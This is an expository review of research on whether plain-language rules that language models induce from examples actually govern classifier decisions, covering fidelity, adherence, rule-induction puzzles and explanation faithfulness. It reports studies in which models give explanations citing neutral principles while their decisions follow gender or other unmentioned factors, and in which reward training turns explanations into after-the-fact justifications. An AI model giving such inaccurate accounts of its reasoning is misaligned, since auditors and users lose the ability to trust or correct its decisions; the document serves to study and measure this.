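# Do natural-language rules that language models write from examples mean what they say?

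## What it means for a written rule to govern a classifier

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, such as spam and legitimate mail, or posts that a website permits and posts that it removes. For decades engineers built classifiers either by writing the rules themselves, as in keyword filters, or by training a statistical model on examples that people had labelled. The trained model's decisions depend on numbers that people can't readily interpret. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, make it possible to combine the two approaches. One model reads the labelled examples and writes a general rule in plain language that would account for the labels, a step called rule induction. A model or an ordinary program then applies the rule to new cases.

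Written rules are appealing because a moderator, a lawyer or a customer can read them, object to a clause and strike it out. This assumes that the classifier's decisions come from the text. The classifier might have made the same decisions without the rule, and a reader could not tell this from the wording.

### A rule and its reader

Suppose a language model, the rule-writer, reads a few hundred text messages, each marked "spam" or "legitimate", and writes a rule for a spam filter, "Flag deceptive offers." Call this text h. The rule cannot label a new message x by itself, so an executor, I, has to take the rule and the message together and return a label. In the notation of *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (Qiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), I(h) is the function that results when executor I reads text h, and I(h)(x) is the label this function gives to x.

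In their set-up, the executor never sees the examples the rule-writer worked from, so whatever it needs must be in the rule's text or already in the executor. A conventional program has almost none of this built in. In some of their tasks, a language model translated the plain-language rule into Python code, which the computer then ran. *RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) describes a tool that divides the work similarly. A language model writes executable rules from a task description and labelled examples and repairs them where they fail on held-out cases. A deterministic program then does all the classifying.

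When a language model applies a written rule about deception, the result also depends on what the model learned to count as deceptive from a large part of the internet, and on how well it follows instructions. GPT-4 in 2023 often misapplied rules it had proposed. Qiu and colleagues mention in a footnote that different interpreters could apply the same rule differently, and this is the main difficulty when the interpreter is a language model.

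Models can differ widely in how often they follow an arbitrary written rule. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, tested seven open models that return a probability for each permitted answer and generate no text. The models classified invented emergency-room notes under instructions that any note with the code word "saffron" counts as immediate, whatever the symptoms, which in one note were those of a minor sunburn. Across 300 cases with rules of this kind, a model with 421 million parameters never complied when it had to choose among three levels of urgency, and complied 7% of the time on a yes-or-no question. A model with 0.8 billion parameters complied 23% and 55% of the time, respectively. The five models with between 3 and 27 billion parameters complied in 85 to 96% of cases.

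Even the larger models mostly applied a rule about "velvet" to the word "velvetwood", which Delaunay counts as an error. One could argue either way. The rule's wording leaves open whether "velvetwood" counts, so the result depends on the executor.

An ordinary policy leaves far more open to interpretation than a code word does. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave several models the same moderation policy of about 3,000 words from the social network Bluesky. Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) labeled a crude insult aimed at Christ "intolerance", while Qwen3.5 labeled it "rude". Two human assessors did not agree on which label was better. On a thousand random posts, Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 score of 0.60 with this policy and GPT-5.6 reached 0.41. (F1 combines the share of flagged posts that deserved a flag with the share of posts deserving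 a flag that the model caught.) A rule's effect therefore depends on the model that reads it, and an auditor who approves h does not know which posts will be flagged unless I is also specified.

### Policies that people write and rules that models induce

People, rather than language models, wrote most of the written rules in use, often as a codebook, a document that defines each category and explains how to handle borderline cases. *An Empirical Analysis of SMS Scam Detection Systems* (2022) includes a small codebook of eight rules for labelling text messages by hand, one of which covers messages that ask the recipient to contact a number. The researchers drew up the rules after studying labelled messages, so rules written by people can also be based partly on examples.

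A policy that people debated and adopted has authority over the labels, so a label that conflicts with it is presumably wrong. But if a model inferred the rule from labeled examples, we should doubt the rule first, because those examples were its only justification.

For a long time, annotators read an organisation's policy and labelled thousands of items under it, and engineers trained a model on the labels. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer practice, in which the organisation puts the policy itself in the prompt of a general language model and asks the model to classify content under it. Palla and colleagues write that "writing for machines relies on machine interpretation". Without the labelled dataset, there is no averaging over many annotators to smooth out misreadings.

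A policy that a committee debated for a year and a rule that a model wrote in ten seconds are both h, a string in a prompt, and the question about I(h)(x) is the same for both. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) point out in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that the model's developer has also given the model instructions with higher priority than this string, so what looks like a hard rule is one instruction among several.

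Regulators have taken an interest in such instructions because they can read them. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026), a review of 287 papers on system-level instructions, finds that governing a model through its instructions rests on two assumptions: that reading the instructions reveals what the system is meant to do, and that writing a constraint into them makes the system behave accordingly. Anyone who audits a classifier by reading its rules relies on both assumptions, but the reviewed papers contradict one another about the second.

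### Accuracy, fidelity and adherence

Accuracy is the share of cases x on which the system's label, I(h)(x), matches the reference label y that people agreed on. It doesn't depend on how the system produced its label, so an executor that ignored the text h could still score well.

Fidelity is the share of cases on which an independent reader of the rules predicts the label the system gives. If R stands for that reader, fidelity is the share of cases x for which R(h)(x) = I(h)(x). It doesn't depend on the reference label, so a system can mislabel every case and still have perfect fidelity if the reader predicts each wrong label from the rules.

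Adherence is how much the executor's decisions change when the text of the rules changes, and whether they change in the direction the text requires. To measure it, we change the text from h to h′ and compare I(h)(x) with I(h′)(x) on the same cases.

Raw fidelity figures flatter a system whenever one label is rare. Suppose that a system flags 20 of 100 posts. A person applies the stated rule without seeing the system's decisions and also flags 20, of which 14 are the same. The two agree on those 14 and on the 74 posts that both allow, which makes 88%. But somebody who had never read the rule and guessed "allow" every time would agree with the system on 80%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Two parties who each flagged a fifth of the posts at random would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68 of them, and kappa is the part of the remaining distance that the reader actually covered:

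(0.88 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.625

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so the person who always guesses "allow" gets 0. In the example, 6 of the 20 people whose posts were flagged could not have learned from the rule that the system would flag them.

A reader can also predict a classifier's outputs without using the written rule, by solving the task itself. Researchers call the degree to which an explanation helps someone predict a model's outputs simulatability, and they increasingly use language models to make the predictions. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in this role, including Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters and Gemma 4 with 12 billion. Given only the task and the category names, with no explanation, the models matched the classifier on more than 70% of cases in several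 datasets. The researchers had chosen cases so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, so always giving the correct answer would have scored 50%. The models had solved the task themselves and even shared some of the classifier's mistakes. A fidelity score should therefore be judged by its gain over the score of a reader who never saw the rule.

A stated rule may also be one of many that fit the same decisions. *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) reports a pilot in which two identical calls to a frontier language model gave identical answers on a 360-item test but stated rules that differ on 450 other valid items. The pilot was a single run in an invented setting, so the number itself means little. Still, readers using different rules would have predicted different decisions on those items, and the test set could not have shown which rule was right.

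*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) uses two tests of whether judges follow a written policy. The judges are models that read a safety policy and a log of what an AI agent did, then return "safe" or "unsafe". Rewording the policy without changing its meaning should leave the verdicts unchanged, and relaxing the policy should move verdicts from unsafe to safe. Both tests are needed because a judge that ignored the policy would pass the first. Since the judges sometimes give different verdicts on the identical prompt, the researchers subtract that background rate from the effect of rewording.

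The test used four small, inexpensive models as judges: DeepSeek-V3.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one reversed 32 to 71% of verdicts, and all but one of the 398 reversals were in the right direction. The policy's text therefore does affect the verdicts, though a judge could produce this result by picking up the policy's general tone and missing its clauses. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy, without changing its substance, also reversed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the background rate. A larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, did better. The lenient policy changed 59% of its verdicts, all in the right direction, and rewording had no effect beyond the background rate. Judges that respond to the text can still disagree with each other, however, and pairs of them agreed on between 63 and 88%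 of identical items.

### Why high accuracy settles neither of the others

An executor that can already recognize spam will sort it correctly under a good rule, a vague rule or no rule. The category name alone can be enough. Researchers use the term "label prior" for what a model associates with a name such as "spam" or "hate speech" before it is given a definition. One check, the swap test, attaches each definition to a different category name to see whether the decisions follow the definition or the name.

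Delaunay's smallest model was the most accurate of those tested at judging whether one sentence follows from another, with 96% correct, yet it almost never followed the planted override. Knowing its accuracy would not have let anyone predict this. The two figures come from different tasks, however, so they do not show that the model reached high accuracy while going against its instructions.

Training for accuracy can make a model's written reasoning less faithful to the policy. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained moderation models that received the policy in the prompt, wrote their reasoning and then gave a label. When the reward depended only on the final label, explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. The models increasingly justified their labels after the fact, and their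 grounding in the policy did not improve.

In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) count an explanation as faithful if it accurately describes a model's behaviour on a wide range of new cases, including unusual ones. They add that a perfect score would not prove that the model uses the rule "contains the word 'lizard'", because it might use "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'" and never have been tested on the invented word. That example is far-fetched, but the same problem is common with features that real messages contain.

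### Four spam filters

A spurious cue is a feature that correlates with the label in the examples but is not part of the intended concept. For example, spam texts often include a phone number to call, but so do legitimate texts such as dentist reminders. A rule-writer that sees mostly spam with numbers and legitimate messages without them may well write "Flag messages with a phone number". An executor may also react to phone numbers, whatever rule it is given.

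Suppose that 100 of 1,000 messages are deceptive offers. Of these, 90 contain a phone number, and so do 20 of the 900 honest messages. The text of the rule can mention either deception or phone numbers, and the executor can react to either, which makes four filters. The last two columns cover only the 30 messages that are either deceptive without a phone number or honest with one.

| Text of the rule | What the executor reacts to | Accuracy, all 1,000 | Fidelity, all 1,000 | Accuracy, the 30 | Fidelity, the 30 |
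|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag deceptive offers | Deception | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Flag messages with a phone number | Phone numbers | 97% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Flag deceptive offers | Phone numbers | 97% | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| Flag messages with a phone number | Deception | 100% | 97% | 100% | 0% |

All four filters look respectable on the full set. When the rule names phone numbers and the executor follows it exactly, the filter is bad, but anyone who reads the rule can see the fault and correct it. The filter that reacts to phone numbers under a rule about deceptive offers is more dangerous to an auditor, because it blocks the dentist's message even though its rule looks fine. Its fidelity over all 1,000 messages is 97% and its kappa is still 0.84, and the mismatch shows up only in the 30 awkward messages.

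The filter in the last row sorts every message correctly, but its written rule gives the wrong reason for its decisions. A shop that learns its message was blocked under the phone-number rule will delete the number, and if the offer was deceptive, the filter will block the message again.

The first and last rows could be the same executor, one that checks for deception whatever rule it receives. Under "Flag deceptive offers", it would score 100% on both accuracy and fidelity, including on the awkward messages, but its behaviour would match the rule only by coincidence. Detecting this requires changing the rule and running the messages again.

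## Artificial rules: classifying, stating and applying come apart

Nobody knows the exact rule that separates spam from legitimate mail, so it is hard to tell whether a model's rule for spam is right. To avoid this problem, researchers invent a rule, label examples with it and ask a model to recover it. Two such experiments, run mostly in 2023, separated three easily confused abilities: sorting new cases correctly, writing down the rule that sorts them, and applying a written rule. Both tested models that are long out of date, but more recent work has taken up the same questions.

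### Stating the rule

Sherburn and colleagues built the ArticulateRules dataset from 29 templates for simple rules, such as "contains the word W", "contains a digit" or "words are in alphabetical order". Each item is a string of five words or digits, labelled True or False according to the rule. A model sees a list of labelled strings and then labels a new string, picks the right rule from two options, or writes the rule in its own words. The prompt states that the pattern is simple and can be expressed in plain English.

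Ordinary example strings often fit more than one rule. If "dog" appears only in lower case, the examples don't show whether "DOG" would count. The researchers therefore altered half of the example strings, for instance by changing the case of a word, putting a space inside it or swapping in a synonym. They then tested the models on ordinary strings and on strings altered in a way the examples had not shown.

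The table shows results for prompts with 64 labelled examples. Each score averages the three templates on which that model classified ordinary strings best, so these are favourable conditions. Guessing would score about 50% in every column except the last, where it would score zero.

| Model | Labels ordinary strings | Labels altered strings | Picks the rule from two | Writes the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
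| Ada (350 million parameters) | 96% | 82% | 51% | 0% |
| Curie (13 billion) | 94% | 76% | 44% | 1% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 99% | 90% | 45% | 7% |
| GPT-4 (size undisclosed) | 100% | 93% | 100% | 72% |

Ada labelled most of the altered strings correctly but never wrote the rule. GPT-4 always recognised the right rule when it was one of two options, but still wrote a wrong one more than a quarter of the time. The researchers read hundreds of the written rules. Every wrong one they found contradicted labelled examples in the prompt, so applying the rule to those examples would have revealed the mistake.

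Further training widened the gap between how well GPT-3 classified strings and how well it stated the rule. After training on several hundred more labelled strings, both ordinary and altered, it classified both kinds with more than 90% accuracy on ten templates, but it failed in all 200 attempts to write the rule. The researchers then trained it on correct explanations for nine of the templates and tested it on the tenth, rotating through all ten. It still scored 0% on seven templates, and 5%, 15% and 40% on the other three.

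Before any training on explanations, the same model labelled strings perfectly under rules of the form "does not contain the word W", but on multiple-choice questions it picked the correct description of the rule only 17% of the time, far below chance. Sherburn and colleagues suggest that a model might pick whichever option most resembles the strings, which would lead it away from the correct description when the rule is about an absent word.

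Many of the rules the trained GPT-3 wrote were close but wrong. When the correct rule was that the input contains the word "bat" at least 3 times, it wrote that the input repeats "bat" and contains "bat", which would also allow a string with two. When the correct rule was that the string must end with "sharp", it wrote that the string contains "sharp" and a noun. A reviewer who skims such a rule sees the right word and may well approve it.

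Even a correct statement doesn't prove that the model classifies by the rule it states. The prompt that asks for the rule also contains the labelled examples, so the model can infer a rule from them as an outsider would, or write whatever text is most likely to come next. It might be labelling the strings by some other process. Sherburn and colleagues therefore call a good score necessary but insufficient for a faithful self-explanation, and propose checking whether the model uses the same internal features to classify and to state the rule. A wrong statement is easier to interpret because it fails to describe the model's behaviour, whatever process produced the labels.

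This caveat matters most when one model both classifies and explains itself. If a separate executor receives the written rule, the rule must be good and the executor must follow it, but the rule doesn't have to describe how its writer would have sorted the cases.

### Applying the rule

Qiu and colleagues gave GPT-4 four sets of puzzles. In one set, called MiniSCAN, 14 examples show how to translate commands made of invented words, such as "dax", into sequences of colours. The tasks in the other three sets are to work out which objects switch on a machine, which operation turns one list of numbers into another, and how a small coloured grid changes.

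To find a rule, GPT-4 first proposed up to five candidates. A program applied each one to the examples and kept the rule that got the most right. If that rule failed on some examples, GPT-4 received a list of the failures, with the expected and actual outputs, and revised the rule. The process repeated until a rule fitted every example or three rounds had passed.

Without writing any rule, GPT-4 translated 62% of new MiniSCAN commands correctly but did not get all ten commands right in any of the 100 puzzles. The loop made its answers consistent by having it write down a rule for a program to run. GPT-4 then got 93% of commands right, and all ten right in 85 puzzles.

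Qiu and colleagues then had GPT-4, instead of the program, apply the same rules. The share of MiniSCAN puzzles with every answer right fell from above 80% to almost zero. Since the rules had not changed, the whole loss came from how GPT-4 applied them. Prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning did not raise GPT-4's score to the program's level.

Scoring whole puzzles exaggerates the fall. A model that applied the rule correctly to 80% of commands would complete only about 11% of the puzzles, because it must get all ten commands right (0.8^10 ≈ 0.11). But accuracy on single commands also fell sharply in the other models for which the paper lists it. When the models applied their own rules, it fell from 41% to 4% for Claude 2 and from 29% to 3% for GPT-3.5.

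MiniSCAN is also an extreme case, because its rules were lines of a formal grammar that the executor had to apply inside one another, which a parsing program does well. The loss was smaller on the list puzzles, whose rules were in ordinary English. Claude 2 solved 36% of these puzzles when a program ran its rules and 25% when it applied them itself. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 36% and 24%. The list puzzles are the better guide to what might happen with a written moderation policy, though a list of numbers is still very different from a post.

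Models have become better at applying written rules since then, and the larger models in Delaunay's code-word test mostly followed the rule. No one seems to have published a rerun of ArticulateRules or the MiniSCAN comparison on the leading models of 2026, so it is unclear how much of the old gap remains for complicated rules.

Qiu and colleagues also found that GPT-4 seldom dropped a bad rule during the loop and usually added an exception instead. In one puzzle, its first rule was to remove the value 2 from the list. When that failed, it changed the rule to removing 6 if the list contained one and otherwise removing 2. Such a rule fits the examples already seen but is unlikely to fit the next one. A long induced rule full of special cases may well have grown this way.

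The rules also differed from human ones in style. For one grid puzzle, a person wrote that the yellow object slides down and that any row it completes disappears, as in Tetris. GPT-4 wrote a list of conditions on single cells and their neighbours. Each condition is in plain English, but a reader would struggle to predict the next grid from the list.

### Rules from faulty examples

Real datasets contain wrong labels, which makes rule induction harder. When Qiu and colleagues corrupted one of the eight examples in each list puzzle, the share of puzzles that Claude 2 solved fell from 36% to 13%. People also did worse, though their performance fell by a smaller proportion.

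*Patterns Over Principles* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied the problem with newer models: GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and the large open models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. The models had to write each rule as a Python function. A computer then ran the function on ten new cases, so faulty execution could not explain wrong answers. Each prompt contained ten examples and a warning that some might be wrong.

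With one faulty example in ten, the average score often barely changed. DeepSeek-R1 solved 65 of 100 puzzles about the Atbash cipher, which swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on, whether or not the examples included a faulty one. But with the faulty example, it failed 15 puzzles that it had solved with clean examples and solved 15 that it had failed. Some of this difference may be chance, since the model might also solve a different set if it saw identical examples twice. A developer who compared only the two scores would conclude that the faulty example had no effect, even though the rule had gone from working to not working, or the reverse, in 30 of the 100 puzzles.

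When the models failed, they often gave a more familiar pattern instead of the correct one. DeepSeek-R1 mistook the Atbash cipher for the much better known Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by the same number of places. GPT-4o described addition in base 7 as addition in base 8, or as ordinary addition plus a constant. Not every model struggled with base 7. With the best method in the study, DeepSeek-V3 solved 96% of those puzzles, while GPT-4o solved 5%. A model writing rules for spam could likewise give a well-known description of spam that the labels it was given do not support.

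That best method has the model write several rules, each from a random subset of the examples, then runs them all and revises the one that fits the most examples. Some subsets happen to leave out the faulty example. On list puzzles with one faulty example in ten, the method raised GPT-4o's score from 37% to 57% and DeepSeek-V3's from 41% to 65%, compared with asking for a rule directly. Li and colleagues caution that their puzzles are far more formal than rules about social norms.

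### Influences that explanations leave out

Outside invented puzzles, researchers don't know the true rule, but they can still change one feature of a case and see whether the model's decision changes. If it does, and the model's explanation doesn't mention that feature, the explanation is incomplete.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 a hundred times which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations cited age, traits and skills. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. No explanation in either version mentioned gender.

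To measure this across many questions, they had GPT-4o list the concepts in each question, such as the candidates' ages, and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. The effect of a concept C on the answer to question x is

CE(x, C) = the average, over the alternative values c′, of D( P(answer | x with C changed to c′) ‖ P(answer | x) )

Here P is the distribution of the model's answers over 50 responses, smoothed by a statistical model that pools similar concepts, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows the more they differ. The researchers then counted how often the explanations implied that C had mattered. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between this frequency and the divergence across the concepts in a question. A score of 1 means the explanations most often cite the concepts that matter most,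 and a negative score means they tend to cite concepts that matter less.

On questions designed to bring out social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On medical exam questions the scores were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34. Each set had only 30 questions and the uncertainty ranges overlap heavily, so the scores don't support a ranking of the models, but they do make it unlikely that the explanations were complete.

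One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked who was "generally incompetent". All three models nearly always answered that this was undetermined, and the two GPT models explained that the men's behaviour was ambiguous. But when the researchers deleted the information about wealth, both GPT models often named the man who had asked for help with the measurements, although the behaviour was just as ambiguous as before. Matton and colleagues conclude that mentioning wealth had triggered a trained reluctance to answer, which the models had not mentioned in their explanations.

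This matters for a moderator because a safety measure can decide a case without being mentioned, while the explanation cites a clause of the policy. Explanations also left out influential factors on the medical questions, with no social bias involved. In a question about a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choice of treatment, but the model never mentioned it in its explanations. It always cited her vital signs, which had much less effect.

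The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests, many of which perturb the input, do not suit explanations that a model writes about itself. It also points out that asking for an explanation can lower a model's accuracy. If so, a classifier that explains its decisions can behave differently from one that only returns labels, and an audit of one may not apply to the other.

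### Predicting decisions from stated reasons

An explanation can leave out an influence and still be useful. If it helps a reader predict what the system will do with the next case, the reader has learned something about how the system decides.

In *LAMP*, Chen, Ko and colleagues (2025) model a language model's decision using the reasons it gives. They ask the language model to classify a text and list the factors behind its decision, with a weight for each. For a review it classifies as positive, it might give a large weight to praise for the acting and a small one to a complaint about the length. They multiply the weights by random amounts close to 1, return the altered weights to the model and record the probability that it now gives. After many repetitions, they fit a linear equation that predicts the probability from the weights. The coefficients estimate how strongly each stated factor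 affects the decision around that one text.

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large on film reviews, hate speech, clinical cases and prompts that only look harmful. Changes in the weights explained much of the variation in the models' answers, and human judges checked whether each coefficient pointed in the direction they expected.

A model told that praise for the acting now counts for more may give a higher probability just because it is following the prompt, even if the acting played no part in its first decision. The researchers therefore also rewrote the texts to reflect the changed factors. Their equation predicted the new probabilities with less error than methods that assign importance to single words. This is better evidence, although beating those methods is a modest standard. The human judges could confirm only that the coefficients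 were plausible.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest positive result. The study tested 18 models, from Qwen 3 with 0.6 billion parameters to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on yes-or-no questions about heart disease, income, staff turnover and similar subjects. Each model answered a question and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer to another question from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, once with the explanation and once without it.

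The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the score is 0.10 / 0.30, or about 33%.

Explanations from all 18 models helped, closing 11 to 37% of the gap, or 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. Larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family, but size made no clear difference among the proprietary models. The benefit varied by subject, from 43% on diabetes to 6% on moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. Hong and Roth (2026) ran a similar before-and-after comparison in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, with human users as well as model judges, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too.

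Between 5 and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. One of these came from GPT-5.2. In a dilemma where a car could go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women, it chose to go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. With the genders reversed, it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. These models are several years newer than those in the nurse example, but they also explained their choices with a neutral principle while their decisions followed gender.

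To test whether the benefit comes from the model's knowledge of itself, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were better in all five families, by 2 to 4 percentage points on the score above. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some access to their own workings that an outsider lacks. But the borrowed explanations still provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of what the predictors learned was a sensible reason for the answer, which another capable model could have supplied.

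In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found no such self-knowledge in a different kind of test. They searched real conversations for unexpected behaviour and edited the prompts to find its cause. Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", leaving the arithmetic unchanged, the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

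The researchers used thousands of such edits to train models to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 397B both improved substantially, including on types of prompt they had not trained on, and came close to Claude Opus 4.8, which predicted their behaviour from the transcript alone. But when the researchers trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on each other's behaviour, each predicted the other as well as it predicted itself.

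The two findings may be compatible. Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage when they compared free-text explanations, mostly from large models with no special training. Karvonen and colleagues compared yes-or-no predictions from two small models after training, and a small advantage might not show up in that comparison. In both studies, an outsider with enough evidence can predict a model's behavior almost as well as is possible from the model's own account.

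Training models to write better explanations has worked less well than training them to predict. Karvonen and colleagues also trained both Qwen models on written explanations of their own behaviour, then gave the resulting explanations to other models that had to predict the effect of an edit. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because their confident, specific claims about what would change the behaviour were often wrong.

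## Classifiers that consist of written rules

Training a conventional classifier means adjusting numerical parameters until its labels match the examples. In *Verbalized Machine Learning*, Xiao, Bamler and colleagues (2024) proposed adjusting a text instead. They write the classifier in standard notation as f(x; θ), but θ is a passage of English in the prompt of a language model whose own parameters stay fixed. A second model, the optimizer, reads the current passage, ten cases, the labels the first model gave them and the correct labels, then writes a new passage. Whatever the system learns from the examples is therefore contained in θ, which is the same as the rule text h.

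Most of their tests used Llama-3 with 70 billion parameters, but one had GPT-4o sort chest X-rays after learning from 100 labelled images. In one run, the starting text described only a two-way image classification. In another, an added sentence explained that the images were X-rays for identifying pneumonia. The first run ended with rules about visible opacities and uniform texture. The second run's rules mentioned "acute infection" and "pneumatocele formation" and were more accurate on new images. Both runs used the same images and labels, so the medical vocabulary must have come from what GPT-4o already knew.

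An executor can also make mistakes when following a correct text. Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters solved about 80% of a set of school arithmetic problems before training. After one revision, the instructions described the right calculation, but the model still got about 9% of the answers wrong. Later revisions added instructions to check its sums and work in smaller steps, which raised its accuracy to 98%. These additions compensated for this model's weaknesses and added no information about the problems.

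### Narrative Learning

Baker (2025), in *It's 2025*, applied the idea to tables of data and compared the results with standard classifiers that people can read. An "overseer" model writes the instructions, and a cheaper "underling" model uses them to label one case at a time. The first instruction is "choose randomly". After each round, the overseer receives the underling's scores and a few training cases that the underling got right and wrong, then writes a new version. The process stops after three rounds without improvement on separate validation data. Because the instructions varied a lot in quality, the final classifier takes a majority vote across three versions.

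The overseers were 14 commercial models, from GPT-3.5 to o3 and Claude Opus 4. The underlings were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, whose sizes OpenAI has not disclosed. Baker first tried phi-4, a smaller open model, but it could not follow the instructions.

One of the datasets lists passengers on the Titanic, and the task is to predict who survived. Any language model has already learned from its training data that women and first-class passengers were more likely to live, so it could write a good rule without looking at the examples, and an underling could do well even with a poor rule. Baker therefore disguised the data. Passengers became patients, their ages were tripled and became months of treatment, and their boarding ports became Melbourne, Delhi and Lisbon. In other datasets, breast tumours became exoplanets and German borrowers became coral reefs. Baker also invented three datasets,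 with 200 cases each and varying amounts of noise.

| Dataset | Best standard method | Narrative Learning | Always guessing the commoner class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 76.5% | 78.4% | 46.3% |
| Breast tumours | 85.2% | 89.4% | 38.9% |
| German credit | 71.0% | 68.1% | 69.1% |
| Invented, no noise | 83.2% | 85.0% | 31.5% |
| Invented, 10% noise | 62.1% | 80.0% | 23.1% |
| Invented, 20% noise | 68.3% | 75.0% | 31.5% |

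Narrative Learning came first on five of the six datasets, but on the credit data it did slightly worse than always giving the same answer. The absolute figures are doubtful, because with two classes, always guessing the more common one should be right about half the time or more. Figures of 23% and 39% therefore suggest a calculation error. Baker also reports 100% accuracy on the noisiest invented dataset in the text but 75% in the results table. The ranking may still be right, although on the noise-free dataset Narrative Learning probably got only one or two more cases right than the best standard method.

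The rules varied greatly. OpenAI's o1 wrote a list that anyone could apply. Translated back to the Titanic, it predicts death for passengers with four or more siblings or spouses aboard, for males who boarded at Southampton and were at least 3.33 years old, and for women who boarded at Queenstown with a ticket costing less than 7.7. It predicts that everyone else survives. The age limit is strange because the disguised data presented ages as months of treatment, so 3.33 years appeared as 10 months. GPT-4o used a limit of 33.33 years, which appeared as 100 months. Both models seem to have picked a round number instead of searching for the best dividing line.

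Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote several pages that gave the fare a weight of 40% and called for an "adaptive sigmoid function with enhanced sensitivity". It gave no formula for the function, so nobody could calculate a prediction from the text. An underling must still answer 0 or 1 for every passenger, so it has to fill in most of the procedure itself. Baker checked whether newer overseers used a richer vocabulary, as a proxy for difficulty, and found no significant trend. That check would not detect the missing formulas that make Haiku's text hard to apply. Baker did not test whether people could apply the rules, and nobody seems to have published a rerun with the models of 2026.

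### What passes through the text

The underling never sees the labelled training examples as a set. If D stands for those examples, then once the rule text h is fixed, D has no further influence on the label of a new case x:

P(label | x, h, D) = P(label | x, h)

The training data can affect decisions only through the text of the rules, which is an advantage for an auditor. If the people who labelled the examples were biased, their bias can affect a new case only through something in that text, though perhaps indirectly, such as through a fare limit that stands in for social class. In a conventional classifier, the same bias could be hidden among millions of numbers.

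But the executor still fills any gaps in h with assumptions from its own training. Deleting a biased clause removes what the system learned from D, but an executor that already has the same bias may still produce biased results. The equation also assumes that the executor was not trained on D, which is unlikely for data as famous as the Titanic dataset. Disguising the data prevents the executor from recognizing it, but the disguise may bring in other assumptions. If the data is presented as patient records, for example, the model may predict as if longer treatment helps.

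Wang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Interpretable Learners*, went further to keep prior knowledge out. They replaced the names of bird species with labels such as "class_1", so the models could not use what they already knew about the names. They also collected pictures of creatures from Palworld, a video game released after the models' training data ended. Their classifier is a decision tree with a written rule at each branching point. A model summarizes the patterns in the examples as a rule, the rule sorts the examples into branches, and the model then writes another rule for the branch with the most errors. This keeps each prompt short, which helps because the models made more mistakes when one instruction contained many conditions.

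Using rules written by GPT-4V, Gemini 1.5 Flash identified 96% of the creatures in the Palworld pictures. Human raters who applied the same rules got 90% right. With ProtoTree, an older method whose tree uses pieces of images instead of written rules, the raters got 73% right. If the raters and Gemini judged the same pictures, they agreed on at least 86% of them, because their combined errors cover at most 14%. So the written rules contained most of what a reader needed, at least for telling apart a few cartoon creatures. All the models in the study are now old, and the raters' accuracy on individual sets of creatures ranged from 70 to 100%.

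A model that applies a written policy may have to fill in much that the policy leaves unstated, as an investment example shows. In *Policy Induction*, Mu, Ternasky and colleagues (2025) had language models write a policy for predicting which startup founders will succeed. A model revises the policy after reading about past founders and whether they succeeded, and human experts can edit the result. GPT-4o-mini then applies the policy to new founders, answering only "True" or "False".

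The published policy's 18 rules require audited revenue, patents checked in public databases, figures on customer retention, and references that support the founder's claims. But GPT-4o-mini receives only a summary of the founder's LinkedIn profile and Crunchbase entry, and it cannot look up patents. An investor who reads the policy might believe that the system rejected a founder for lack of audited accounts, when it never received any founder's accounts.

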